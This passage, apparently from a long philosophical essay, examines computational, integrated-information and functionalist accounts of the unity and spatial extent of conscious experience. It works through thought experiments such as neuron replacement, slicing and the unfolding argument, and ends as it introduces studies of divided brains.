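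The same people also judged whether the taps were simultaneous. The model fitted both tasks well, but the starting probability of a common cause was lower for simultaneity (0.65) than for ownership (0.83 in this analysis). This difference explains how someone can notice that the taps don't match and still feel that the rubber hand is theirs. People with a higher starting probability in one task tended to have a higher one in the other (correlation 0.71).

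All this concerns which hand belongs to the person, not why a hand feels as though it fills a volume. Both hands stayed in the same place throughout, and the model outputs only a yes or a no. An earlier model, in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, also includes signals about where the hand is, but knowing a hand's location is not enough to represent it as having a front, a back and an inside.

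A functionalist could extend these models by adding a stored body shape, like the one Blaise and colleagues' experiment suggests people use. The brain would infer the position and size of each part of the shape from touch, sight, balance and the muscles, and would treat the space between the surfaces as part of the body. The felt volume would then come from the stored shape, and the brain would use causal inference to decide which signals to attach to it. Phantom limbs fit this account well. As Williford and colleagues point out, someone can feel a missing arm at a particular place in space, so the felt arm can't depend on signals from an actual arm.

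This is a reasonable sketch, but nobody seems to have turned it into a model that predicts when the body feels solid, when it feels hollow and when people don't feel it at all. So the computational account of bodily extent is less developed than the account of ownership.

### Keeping the surroundings still

Each time someone moves their eyes, the image of the scene slides across the retina, yet the scene seems to stay where it is. To keep track of a tree's direction from the body, the brain has to combine the tree's position in the image with the direction of the eyes in the head and of the head on the body:

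$$\theta_{\text{tree}}=\theta_{\text{image}}+\theta_{\text{eyes}}+\theta_{\text{head}}$$

If a tree is 30° to the right and the person is looking straight ahead, the image contributes all 30°. If they turn their head 5° and their eyes another 20° towards the tree, the image contributes only 5°, but the total is still 30°.

The signals are noisy, so the brain also has to weigh them. Suppose the balance organs indicate that the head has turned 12°, with a typical error of 2°, while the neck indicates 9°, with a typical error of 1°. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each signal by one over the square of its typical error. The neck signal then counts four times as much as the balance signal, and the estimate is 9.6°.

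*Active inference* is a general framework for modelling perception and action as this kind of estimation. It gives the brain a *generative model*, which predicts sensory signals from their assumed causes and uses its errors to correct its beliefs. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain that perception minimises a quantity called *variational free energy*:

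$$F=\underbrace{D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{E_{q(s)}[\ln p(o\mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $o$ stands for the sensory signals and $s$ for their possible causes. Complexity measures how much the brain's new beliefs $q(s)$ differ from its earlier beliefs $p(s)$, and accuracy measures how well the new beliefs predict the signals. When the image of the tree slides across the retina, the brain could explain it by supposing that the whole landscape has swung to one side. But this would require a large change in belief and wouldn't explain the signals from the neck and the balance organs. If the brain already expected the eyes and head to turn, it can explain all these signals with little change in belief by supposing that the tree stayed still. When someone gently presses the side of one eye with a finger, the scene seems to jump, because the image moves without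 the usual command to the eye muscles.

In active inference, the brain also chooses actions by predicting their results, so its model can include what the person would see if they turned round, as well as what they see now. This helps with the difficulty about the tractor, because the model can represent the tractor as 20 metres behind the person while they look at the sky.

Cyriel Pennartz's *neurorepresentationalism* puts less emphasis on action. He thinks conscious experience is the brain's best guess about the body and its surroundings, combining all the senses into a single survey that people use for planning. On this view, the brain keeps the scene stable by comparing the senses with one another. If signals from the balance organs and muscles indicate that the person has turned, the brain can attribute the shift in the visual image to the turn and perceive the surroundings as still.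 *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches with integrated information theory as part of a joint project to test all three.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues review evidence that the senses share a common space. People seem to judge visual directions from a point 4 or 5 cm behind the bridge of the nose. Blindfolded sighted people judge the directions of sounds in front of them from the same point, while people blind from birth judge them from midway between the ears. People born blind can also draw arrangements of objects from imagined viewpoints about as well as blindfolded sighted people, so representing a layout from a viewpoint doesn't depend on ever having been able to see.

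These models explain why the tree seems to stay put and how the person can point to it without looking. They explain the expanse between the tree and the tractor less well, because a model could keep both positions up to date without representing anything in between, like the program that stored only the coordinates of the ovals. Active inference allows a model to represent a whole array of places but doesn't require it to.

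### Broadcasting, predicting and looping back

In *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes. As Rudrauf and colleagues describe it, the workspace combines information from the senses and memory for use in planning and decision-making. If the sky and the tractor are both in the workspace, the person can compare them, remember them together and mention them in one sentence.

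This is a good explanation of access unity. Whether it also explains phenomenal unity depends on whether people can experience things together that they can't use together. The person on the grass also feels the ground and some hunger, and the workspace may not have room for all of this. A defender could reply that the workspace contains a rough summary of the whole scene, or that the person is aware of the ground only when information about it enters the workspace. The first reply fits well with Rosenholtz's account of peripheral vision. The second implies that experience contains much less than people think.

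Workspace theory also doesn't specify a spatial layout. The workspace's contents could be a list, and broadcasting a list wouldn't make its items seem spread out. Rudrauf and colleagues regard their projective space as a way to supply this layout. The workspace would then contain a scene arranged around a viewpoint, so the sky and the tractor would be together in one space as well as available to the same processes.

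In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported on a workspace in language models. If some contents of a language model are available to many of its later processes, the model has part of what global workspace theory requires. It may still lack a felt field, because a workspace could contain the information that the sky is wide without having parts that stand for neighbouring patches of sky. A language model's descriptions of experience can't settle the question, because it learned to write from people who describe their experience.

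Wiese's computational account explains unity mainly through prediction. In a hierarchy of generative models, lower levels deal with small, quickly changing features, and higher levels deal with larger, longer-lasting regularities. For example, a higher-level estimate that a tractor is crossing the next field predicts the beat of the engine, the direction of the sound and a slight trembling of the ground. If the engine slows, the person expects the trembling to slow too. On Wiese's view, these experiences form a whole because a single prediction connects them.

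Causal inference in the rubber-hand illusion works in a similar way. The brain attributes the seen tap and the felt tap either to one cause, in which case the person experiences a single touch on the rubber hand, or to separate causes. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a shared prediction can join experiences from different senses. It also fits Wiese's claim that unity comes in degrees, since the evidence for a common cause varies in strength.

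The model is harder to apply to the sky and the tractor, which have no common cause. A very high level might predict both from the fact that the person is lying in a field, but such a general estimate would hardly connect the exact blue of the sky with the exact pitch of the engine. Wiese can say that the lower levels supply the detail while the higher level supplies the connection. He would then accept that some of what people experience together is only weakly connected, which he already believes.

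In *A Beautiful Loop* (2025), Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria propose a third mechanism. They think consciousness has three requirements:

1. The system generates a model of the world, which determines what it can know and act on.
2. Possible interpretations compete to enter this model, and those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run win. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria call this *Bayesian binding*.
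3. The system feeds the resulting model back through all its levels, so that the model becomes part of what it models. They call this *epistemic depth*.

The third requirement involves controlling *precision*, the weight that the system gives to each prediction error. For example, the system should rely less on vision in poor light. In this account, a further model estimates how much to trust every part of the system at once, and its estimates then affect every part.

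The loop can connect the sky with the tractor even though nothing predicts both. If the person becomes anxious about the tractor, the system gives more weight to sounds and less to the sky. The two experiences belong together because each contributes to and depends on the same global state. The loop is therefore better suited than Wiese's hierarchy to explaining the unity of everything a person experiences.

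But shared influence may be too common to explain unity. The temperature of a house depends on every room, and a central thermostat affects every room in return, yet the house has no unified experience. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria can fairly reply that the house has no model of the world and no competition between interpretations, but then the loop doesn't explain unity on its own. It explains how the contents of a world model affect one another, and we still need a reason to think that this amounts to experiencing them together.

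Each mechanism joins experiences by letting them affect something in common. This may or may not also give a system the integration that integrated information theory requires. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, simulated agents that learned to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Agents with lower free energy tended to have more integrated information. The correlation was weak in some cases and got stronger as the generative models got bigger.

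This suggests that good prediction and integration may often go together, but it doesn't reconcile the two theories. Langer and colleagues calculated integrated information for the variables in the generative model. A supporter of integrated information theory would instead apply the calculation to the chips that ran the program, and could get a different answer.

### No picture of the scene in the brain

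Jerome Feldman raised an objection to any account of this sort in *The Neural Binding Problem(s)* (2013). People seem to see a stable, detailed scene across the whole visual field. Early visual areas map the retinal image, but these maps are finely detailed only near the centre, and their contents shift whenever the eyes move. Later areas respond to objects more stably but record their locations much less precisely. Feldman argued that we know enough about the visual system to rule out any map in it that matches this apparent scene. He concluded that neuroscience cannot explain this experience, and he connected this problem with that of why there is experience at all.

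A functionalist can reply that a scene can stay stable without a stable picture of it. A computer game keeps a castle in the same place by storing its shape and position, and calculates a view of it when the player turns towards it. The projective model similarly distinguishes an unconscious *world model*, which represents objects and where they are, from the field of consciousness, which presents them from a viewpoint. In the brain, the stable information could be spread over many areas, with coarse positions in some, object shapes in others, and fine detail only where the person is looking.

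This is a good answer to the problem of stability, but the game still calculates a picture for the screen. Williford and colleagues suggest that the brain contains something like a rendering engine, which produces the view from the world model. If its output is a detailed scene, that scene is the map that Feldman said doesn't exist. If it isn't, functionalists need to explain why the scene seems detailed.

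The experiments on peripheral colour, in which many people failed to notice that most of a scene had turned grey, can provide part of the explanation. If people experience less detail than they think, the brain doesn't need a map of all the detail they think they experience. O'Regan and Noë's suggestion that people can always look for more detail explains why the gaps don't bother them. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) offers a slightly richer alternative, in which the sensory contents of a constantly updated world model remain available to a diffuse awareness while the person focuses on one part of the model.

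Even a scene with little detail has a spatial layout, so the functionalist still needs something in the brain that represents that layout. But the representation can be coarse, and its parts can be in different brain areas.

Feldman's objection is at least as hard to answer on the other theories. Haun and Tononi think felt space corresponds to causes and effects in grids of neurons. If those grids are in the early visual areas, whatever they represent also shifts with each eye movement, so the grids don't explain why the sky seems to stay still. Most field theories have the same problem because the brain's electromagnetic field follows the activity of its neurons. A computational account at least offers a way for the scene to stay stable while the neural activity that represents it changes.

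### Whether the models explain only what people say and do

Chancel and colleagues' data are answers to a yes-or-no question. A critic could say that their model explains why people *report* that a rubber hand is theirs, and that the other models explain reports, judgements and movements, but that none of them explains why anyone feels anything.

Some of the researchers seem to accept much of this. Whyte and colleagues say their approach is more about the properties of systems that show the phenomena associated with consciousness than about how consciousness arises. Rudrauf and colleagues concentrate on building an experimentally testable model of the geometry of first-person experience, and set aside the question of how that geometry arises.

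The models also describe the internal calculations that link inputs to outputs. The Bayesian model and the fixed cut-off would give almost the same answers if the view were always clear, but they calculate them differently. By varying the noise, Chancel and colleagues found evidence about which calculation people perform. This evidence matters to functionalists who think that the algorithm determines what someone experiences.

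Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues gave simulated agents the same search task and the same drive to reduce uncertainty, but different internal geometries. With Euclidean geometry, no movement seemed more informative than staying still, so the agents had no reason to approach an object whose position was uncertain. With projective geometry, approaching the object magnified it in the agent's internal space and made the expected information more valuable, so the agents moved towards it. The geometry was part of how the agents chose what to do, not just a way for the researchers to describe them. The result also offers a possible reason for a brain to represent the world from a viewpoint.

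But this still concerns behaviour, and an agent told to approach uncertain objects would do the same without any projective geometry. To get from the right internal structure to experience, functionalists have to claim that the structure *is* the experience. Williford and colleagues compare a conscious process with the relevant computation and suggest that the two might be identical. Scientists would have to discover this identity, so the fact that we can imagine the computation without the experience wouldn't count against it. They add that introspection can't tell us everything about what consciousness is, which makes such imagined cases even less reliable.

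They also argue that the process must be computational. Projective transformations of three-dimensional space use four coordinates, but the brain has only three spatial dimensions, so the fourth can't be a physical direction in the brain and the brain must calculate it. This counts against the view that the head contains a literal copy of the projective space. But physical systems can have many more than three variables. Four interacting voltages could represent the four coordinates, and a field theorist could still say that the experience depends on the physical voltages and not on the calculation they carry out.

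Computer games use the same matrices to draw landscapes, and hardly anyone thinks that a game experiences the sky as open. Williford and colleagues agree that running their model isn't enough for consciousness. They think the existing simulations lack the necessary scale and organised complexity, and that a system closer to a human or animal brain could be conscious. They may be right, but the equations don't specify how much complexity is needed or what kind. The projective model could therefore be correct about the layout of experience but leave out what distinguishes a system that has experience from one that doesn't.

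## Whether the unity of an experience requires unity in the machinery

Integrated information theorists and field theorists both look for something physical that is unified in the way experience is. The idea that experience requires something unified is much older than neuroscience. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged so that someone could walk into it like a mill. They would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs only to simple substances, which have no parts.

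### Twelve men and one sentence

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James imagined twelve men standing in a row, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they concentrate, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Immanuel Kant had used a similar example in 1781, with the words of a verse, to state an argument that he went on to criticise. Applied to the person in the field, it goes roughly as follows:

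1. The person has one experience that includes both the sky and the tractor.
2. In a machine, one part would register the sky and another the tractor.
3. States of separate things don't add up to one experience.
4. So no machine could have the person's experience.
5. The person does have it, so whatever has the experience isn't a machine and has no separate parts.

Kant objected to premise 3, on which the argument depends. He said that the unity of a thought doesn't prove that the thinker is simple, because many things acting together might produce one thought, just as the movements of a body's parts together make up the movement of the body. James's example makes the premise look obvious, but the men in it don't act together, whereas the parts of a brain constantly affect one another.

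But letting the men interact doesn't obviously help. If they whisper their words along the row until everyone knows the sentence, each of the twelve men will think the whole sentence, but the row still won't have a thought of its own. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China using radios to play the part of a brain's neurons. Many people find it hard to believe that the nation would then have an experience of its own.

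But brain cells also just exchange signals, and nobody who examined them one at a time would guess that a brain has experiences. Anyone who uses Leibniz's mill against computers therefore has to explain why it doesn't count equally against brains. Integrated information theorists and field theorists answer that brains have a physical unity that most machines lack.

### One country on two pages

Another reply relies on the distinction between a *vehicle*, the physical state that represents something, and its *content*, what it represents. A vehicle needn't have the properties it represents. The word "red" can be printed in black, and an atlas can show one undivided country on two separate pages. Dennett applied this to time, arguing that the brain can represent two events as simultaneous without representing them at the same moment. In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley warned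 more generally against assuming that vehicles and contents have the same structure. So scattered brain states could represent the sky and the tractor as parts of one scene.

A realist about unity can accept this and reply that the experiencing itself is unified, not only what the person represents. If each of the twelve men reads a card with the whole sentence on it, each man's thought has a unified content, but there are still twelve thoughts. Similarly, the atlas shows one country on two pages, and the realist is asking about the number of pages.

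Both the axiom of integration that Tononi and Boly defend and Bayne and Chalmers's relation of subsumption are about experiences in this sense. Hurley denied that content could explain unity, as her example of two matching streams suggests.

The realist's reply seems right, but it doesn't bring back simple substances. Two people in different cities, each with their own board, can play a single game of chess. Hurley suggested that the unity of a mind depends on a tangle of feedback loops between perception and action, which can run through the body and its surroundings. A functionalist could say that one experience needs one computation, and that many separate parts can perform it together. Philosophers have assessed this idea by imagining that a computation stays the same while the things carrying it out change.

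### Replacing a brain piece by piece

David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that such changes make no difference, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, a paper from the mid-1990s. He imagined replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time:

1. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron would have done, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
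2. Throughout the process, the person says, does and believes the same things.
3. Suppose that the person has no experience once all their neurons are chips. Then their experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron removed an entire experience, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there was a time when the sky looked faintly blue to the person and they sincerely insisted that it was vivid. They were thinking clearly but were badly wrong about their own experience, which is also hard to believe.
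6. So the person probably still has experiences at the end.

Chalmers used a similar case to argue that the character of the experiences also stays the same. Suppose a surgeon installs a silicon copy of part of someone's visual system, with a switch between the copy and the original. If the sky looked blue with one and yellow with the other, flipping the switch would change how it looked, but the person would never notice.

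The argument depends mostly on step 5. Many people in the virtual-reality experiments also failed to notice a loss of colour, but they saw it easily once the researchers pointed it out. Chalmers's person would keep making the mistake however carefully they looked, which seems much stranger.

The argument is less convincing for unity. Suppose the chips gradually split the person's experience into two streams. If Hurley is right, the person might not notice, and attending more carefully wouldn't help. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's argument about colour and still doubt that functional organisation determines how many streams of experience a person has.

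The philosopher Rosa Cao rejects step 1. As Campero and colleagues explain her view, a neuron's function can't be separated from what the neuron is made of. A replacement would need to respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary across its surface and depend on its history, and constantly change its own connections. She thinks the laws of nature, not just the limits of engineering, restrict what else could do all this. If she's right, we can't learn much about chips from the thought experiment, although a functionalist could still say that if something did do the same job, it would support the same experience.

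Integrated information theorists can accept Chalmers's conclusion about some silicon brains. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious as people are if its causal structure were very similar to a human brain's and it met the theory's other requirements, but that a conventional computer simulating the brain would not.

One could extend the replacement to cover that case too. Suppose a single processor takes over the work of two chips, then four, then eight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so after 37 doublings one processor would be simulating all of them. The person would report the same experiences throughout, but according to integrated information theory the large complex in their brain would break up at some point. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to challenge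 the theory. A defender of the theory could accept a sudden loss of experience, because changing a few connections can change which set of units is the most irreducible. They would then also have to accept that the person's reports could stay the same.

### One computer or two

Nick Bostrom used a different kind of gradual change in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), and Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson developed it in *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (2022). Campero and colleagues describe a version with insulated wires. Suppose a computer runs a program that, according to computational functionalism, produces an experience of the sky and the tractor together.

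1. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, dividing each into two working halves.
2. The two halves of each wire were always at the same voltage, so almost no current was flowing across the line of the cut. Both halves therefore carry on as before.
3. The engineer pulls the halves apart and puts them in different rooms. There are now two computers running the same program, so it seems that there should be two experiences.
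4. But moving a computer to another room doesn't create an experience, so there must already have been two when the last piece of insulation went in.
5. The insulation hardly changed what was happening in the computer. So either it created a second experience anyway, or there were two from the start.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson imagined a computer with water-based logic gates, whose streams someone could divide and rejoin with a switch. On a simple count, the number of experiences would alternate between one and two, even though the same water kept flowing in nearly the same way.

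If there were two experiences from the start, it's hard to justify counting only two. Suppose each wire consists of ten strands, and any group of strands that carries the signals counts as running the program. There are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ such groups, so an ordinary-looking computer would have 1,023 identical experiences. Campero and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask whether the insulation is necessary.

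Alternatively, there might be only one experience even after the halves are in different rooms, because both halves run the same program. But suppose the engineer adds the sound of a tractor's horn to the input of one half. There would then be two experiences, so a change in one room would give the computer in the other room an experience of its own. Bostrom also rejected this view for an ethical reason. In a big enough universe, every possible experience probably happens somewhere. If duplicates didn't count as separate experiences, preventing someone's pain would hardly ever reduce the amount of pain that exists.

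Bostrom thought that the number of experiences a computer has could increase gradually from one to two, so at some stage it could have one and a half. He meant that the computer would have more experience of exactly the same kind, not that one experience would be half as vivid. But it's hard to understand what half an additional experience could be if it isn't faint, short or incomplete.

The problem for functionalists depends on the assumption that insulation can't matter if it leaves the actual signals unchanged. Functionalists can reject this assumption because the insulation changes what *would* happen if part of the computer failed. Before the insulation is added, a strong signal in one half of a wire could make up for a weak one in the other half. Afterwards it can't, so the two halves can carry different signals. If two computations are distinct when they can vary independently, the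 insulation creates a second one.

There is still a sudden change if the engineer inserts the insulation one wire at a time. This may be awkward for a functionalist who uses Chalmers's argument, because step 4 treats sudden changes as implausible. But this change is unlike the sudden loss of all experience in Chalmers's case, which changes everything for the person. When one computation becomes two, the resulting experiences are exactly like the original, so nobody finds that anything has changed.

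Campero and colleagues classify slicing as an argument that consciousness is impossible in digital machines. It seems to show something weaker but more general. If it works, the program alone doesn't determine how many experiences there are, whatever hardware runs it. The computer could still have experience. A theory based on neurons faces a similar question, because we can imagine giving every neuron in a brain a twin with the same inputs and outputs, then separating the twins. Slicing is the boundary problem applied to computers. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think it is also a problem for integrated information theory, despite that theory's precise rule for where one complex ends.

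The opposite case is easier to find in ordinary computers. Campero and colleagues report that Derek Shiller has discussed a machine that runs two programs by alternating between them. Both programs use the same physical parts, but if each would produce an experience on its own, it isn't obvious that the two experiences would merge. The most natural functionalist answer is that sharing hardware isn't enough to unify them, because the programs don't affect each other.

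### Which computation a machine performs

Counting computations makes sense only if there is a fact about which computations a machine performs. Campero and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple electronic gate:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

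If 5 volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR.

Hilary Putnam took this kind of worry much further. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A and C. A rock on a hillside also passes through a series of physical states, because its atoms are always moving. We can label its first and third states "A", its second "B" and its fourth "C", and the rock then seems to be running the program. Applied to the unity of experience, the argument is as follows:

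1. Which computation a physical system performs depends on how someone interprets its states.
2. Whether the person's experiences of the sky and the tractor belong together doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.
3. So the computation a system performs can't determine where one experience ends and another begins.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, so most functionalists reject premise 1. On Chalmers's account, a system that runs a program has to do the right thing in every state and for every possible input, whereas the labels on the rock cover only one series of states. But Chalmers showed that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet this requirement for any simple program without inputs, so he also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Very few systems would meet this second requirement for a complicated program.

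Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a logic gate doesn't change how its voltages affect one another, so a functionalist who thinks that experience depends on this pattern of causes needn't decide whether the gate is "really" computing AND.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that the states in a computation must be the system's own. An observer might use a code to group a machine's physical states so that they follow a program, even for many different inputs. But because the grouping came from the observer, the groups may stop behaving like the program's states if someone interferes with the machine. Kanai and Ma say that such a machine *implements* the program but doesn't *intrinsically realise* it, and they think consciousness requires intrinsic realisation.

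These replies make it much more plausible that there are facts about which computation a machine performs, but they don't yet determine the bounds of an experience. Suppose two laptops in different houses are running different programs. If the first is in state $a$ and the second in state $b$, the pair is in state $(a, b)$. The pair will also respond to every combined input as a combined program specifies, so on Chalmers's account it runs that program. His requirement about parts doesn't exclude the combined program, since each half of it corresponds to a different laptop. If some combined programs produced a single experience, we would need a reason to think that the laptops were having two experiences rather than one.

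The obvious reason is that neither laptop affects the other. A functionalist can say that a unified experience requires a computation whose parts depend on one another, as they do in a global workspace or in Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria's loop. This seems sensible, but it explains unity mainly by causal interaction.

Some philosophers object to any theory that makes experience depend on what a system would have done with other inputs. Campero and colleagues discuss a version of this objection that goes back to Tim Maudlin's 1989 work. Suppose a machine runs a program once, and an engineer then blocks every part the machine didn't use on that run. If it runs again with the same input, the same things happen in it. But it would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so on Chalmers's account it isn't running the program. It seems odd that a person's experience could depend on machinery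 that never does anything.

Integrated information theory has the same consequence, because on that theory inactive neurons contribute to experience. So the objection doesn't favour it over computational functionalism. The objection would favour a theory on which experience depends only on what is actually happening, such as some field theories.

Campero and colleagues think the implementation argument, if sound, counts against computational functionalism but leaves open whether digital computers could be conscious. A computer's physical properties might give it experiences even if there were no fact about which program it was running.

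### Four gates and a computer that simulates them

Integrated information theorists deny that performing a particular computation is enough for experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of an electronic tollbooth that opens after eight coins. Three simple systems can do the counting. Each has three on-off units and cycles through eight overall states, moving forward one state per coin, but the systems differ in how their units affect one another. According to the theory, two of the systems are single entities with different cause-effect structures, and the third splits into two entities.

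If we describe each system only by its overall states, all three run the same program. But Chalmers also requires the parts of a program to match the parts of the machine, so he could say that the systems run different programs. The example is therefore a problem for only some functionalists.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, studied a computer that explicitly simulates a small target system of four units, P, Q, R and S. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how it works. The computer has 117 units, including four that store the target's simulated states. It also has a clock, a memory that stores the target's rules, and a multiplexer that combines the stored states with the rules to work out the next states. The computer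 takes eight steps to calculate each step of the target, and then stores the result. Anyone who looked only at the four stored states, once every eight steps, would see exactly what the target does.

The calculations gave very different results for the two systems:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Integrated as a whole | Yes | No |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Cause-effect structure | Many distinctions and relations | Few distinctions and relations in each complex |

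Replacing the target with another four-unit system changed the target's cause-effect structure a lot, but the computer's structures stayed simple and much the same. Marshall and colleagues mention Leibniz's mill, which the result resembles, since someone who walked through the computer looking for one large entity would find 24 small ones. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the whole computer as an aggregate of "dust" that exists only for the people who use it.

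A functionalist might object that the 117 tiny units are the wrong ones to consider, because they could be grouped into four larger units, each corresponding to one unit of the target, if we ignore what happens between updates. Campero and colleagues report that Chalmers has asked why integrated information theory doesn't find consciousness at this level. The theory allows larger units, but Marshall and colleagues explain that each must meet requirements such as being irreducible. They say that the computer's larger units don't correspond to the functions it is simulating, and that bottlenecks prevent it from forming a complex like the target's. For example, all four stored states depend on the same multiplexer, so the computer is hard to divide into four separate units that each do the job of one unit in the target.

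Findlay and colleagues argue that the result for the four-unit system would also hold for a brain, because it doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. Marshall and colleagues add that a bigger computer with the same design could simulate any system and would still fragment. They therefore think that a conventional computer could, in principle, do everything a person does without having the person's experiences.

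This conclusion is about *von Neumann* computers, which have a central processor and store programs in memory. Marshall and colleagues say it doesn't rule out conscious machines. They hope to analyse quantum computers and *neuromorphic* computers, whose parts work in parallel and are connected more like neurons. The chips that run today's AI systems also do many calculations in parallel, so they need their own analysis.

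Bottlenecks are a more convincing explanation of why digital computers fragment than sparse connections. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspected that computers fragment partly because each component is connected to only a few others. But this can't be enough to prevent integration, since each unit in Haun and Tononi's row is connected only to itself and its neighbours, and the row is still integrated.

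The theory's more general claim, that performing the right function isn't enough for experience, concerns computation as such. The claim depends on identifying experience with cause-effect structure, which computational functionalists reject. The calculations show that the two systems differ according to the theory, but they aren't independent evidence that the systems differ in experience.

Tononi and Koch support the general claim by pointing out that a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. Kanai and Ma reply that such comparisons assume consciousness is like gravity or wetness. If it is a kind of organisation, a simulation might really have it, just as a program that simulates a pocket calculator does add numbers. They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks. Integrated information theorists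 have identified a structure that simulations lack, so the remaining disagreement is about whether it is relevant.

### The unfolding argument

In Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, the same gap between function and causal structure becomes an objection to integrated information theory. It is easiest to see with a device that remembers whether a light has ever flashed. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the light flashes at time $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_t$ be the device's memory, which starts at 0. At each step, the device computes

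$$h_t = h_{t-1} \text{ OR } x_t$$

The device is *recurrent*, because it feeds its own output back into itself. To unfold it for three steps, an engineer replaces the one gate with three gates in a row:

$$h_3 = \big((0 \text{ OR } x_1) \text{ OR } x_2\big) \text{ OR } x_3$$

Signals now pass through each gate once and never return, so the row is *feedforward*. It gives the same answer as the recurrent device, but according to integrated information theory a purely feedforward system has no integrated information as a whole. Doerig and colleagues argue as follows:

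1. Scientists study consciousness using people's reports, or other measurements that reliably go with reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there could be a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment that looks only at inputs and outputs could distinguish the two systems.
4. Scientists can't use brain activity or wiring as an independent sign of consciousness, because they are trying to find out how such things relate to consciousness.
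5. So if a theory implies that only one of the systems is conscious, it is either false or impossible to test.

They count reports as outputs and treat electrical stimulation of the brain as just another input. The objection also applies to *recurrent processing theory*, which holds that vision becomes conscious when signals from later visual areas return to earlier ones.

Unfolding a whole brain would be impractical. If the network updated every millisecond for 80 years, unfolding it would take about 2.5 trillion copies. But premise 2 only requires that such a system is possible, and 1,000 copies would be enough for a one-second experiment.

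Premise 4 is the most doubtful. People might learn that a particular brain process indicates consciousness, even if they can't assume so at the start. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, thinks that scientists have to test theories in healthy adults who can report their experience, then apply the successful ones to other systems. If changes in people's cortical connections always went with changes in their reported experience, this would be some reason to believe a theory connecting the two. Imagining a feedforward twin that gave the same reports wouldn't remove that reason, though we couldn't use the twin's reports to confirm that it was unconscious.

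The standard in premise 4 would also exclude too much. Kanai and Ma's earlier version of functionalism illustrates this. It treated two internal states $x$ and $y$ as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible future series of inputs $w$:

$$x \sim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad b_x(w) = b_y(w) \text{ for every } w$$

Here $b_x(w)$ is the output when the system starts in state $x$ and receives the inputs $w$. By this test, a recurrent system is equivalent to its unfolded version, and even to a huge table that lists the right output for every series of inputs. Kanai and Ma now think the test leaves out internal differences that probably matter for consciousness. They would also compare how each system's internal parts respond when someone interferes with them.

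So functionalists who care about the algorithm can't use the unfolding argument against integrated information theory without undermining their own view. For a system with a global workspace, there could also be a second system that gives the same answers but has no workspace. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, nobody could test whether the workspace matters. The argument is safer for functionalists who think only inputs and outputs matter, but they have to accept that the huge table could be conscious.

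Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* to the suggestion that people can rely on their own experience instead. They argue that if experience can change or disappear without affecting any report, it has no effect on reports. People would then have no reason to trust what they say about their own experience, including the reports on which integrated information theorists base their axioms.

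This is a serious worry, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A toy thermometer with "20" painted on it can match a real one in a 20-degree room, but that doesn't show that temperature has no effect on the real one. Similarly, the cause-effect structure of a person's brain might produce their report of a unified experience, even though a feedforward twin could produce the same words in another way. *Only what exists can cause* defends an even stronger view, that a conscious decision causes the action that follows it.

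People can check a thermometer's reading by measuring the temperature another way, but they have no comparable check on whether an unfolded twin or a conventional computer has a unified experience. Experimenters can get better evidence from human brains, because they can study people who are missing connections between parts of the brain and ask them what they experience.

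## Tests on blind regions of the visual field and on divided brains

Because experimenters can't rewire a healthy person's brain to see how their experience changes, they study brains whose wiring is already unusual. Each eye's blind spot leaves a patch of visual cortex that gets no signals from that eye. A stroke can destroy part of the visual cortex, and surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres between the two hemispheres.

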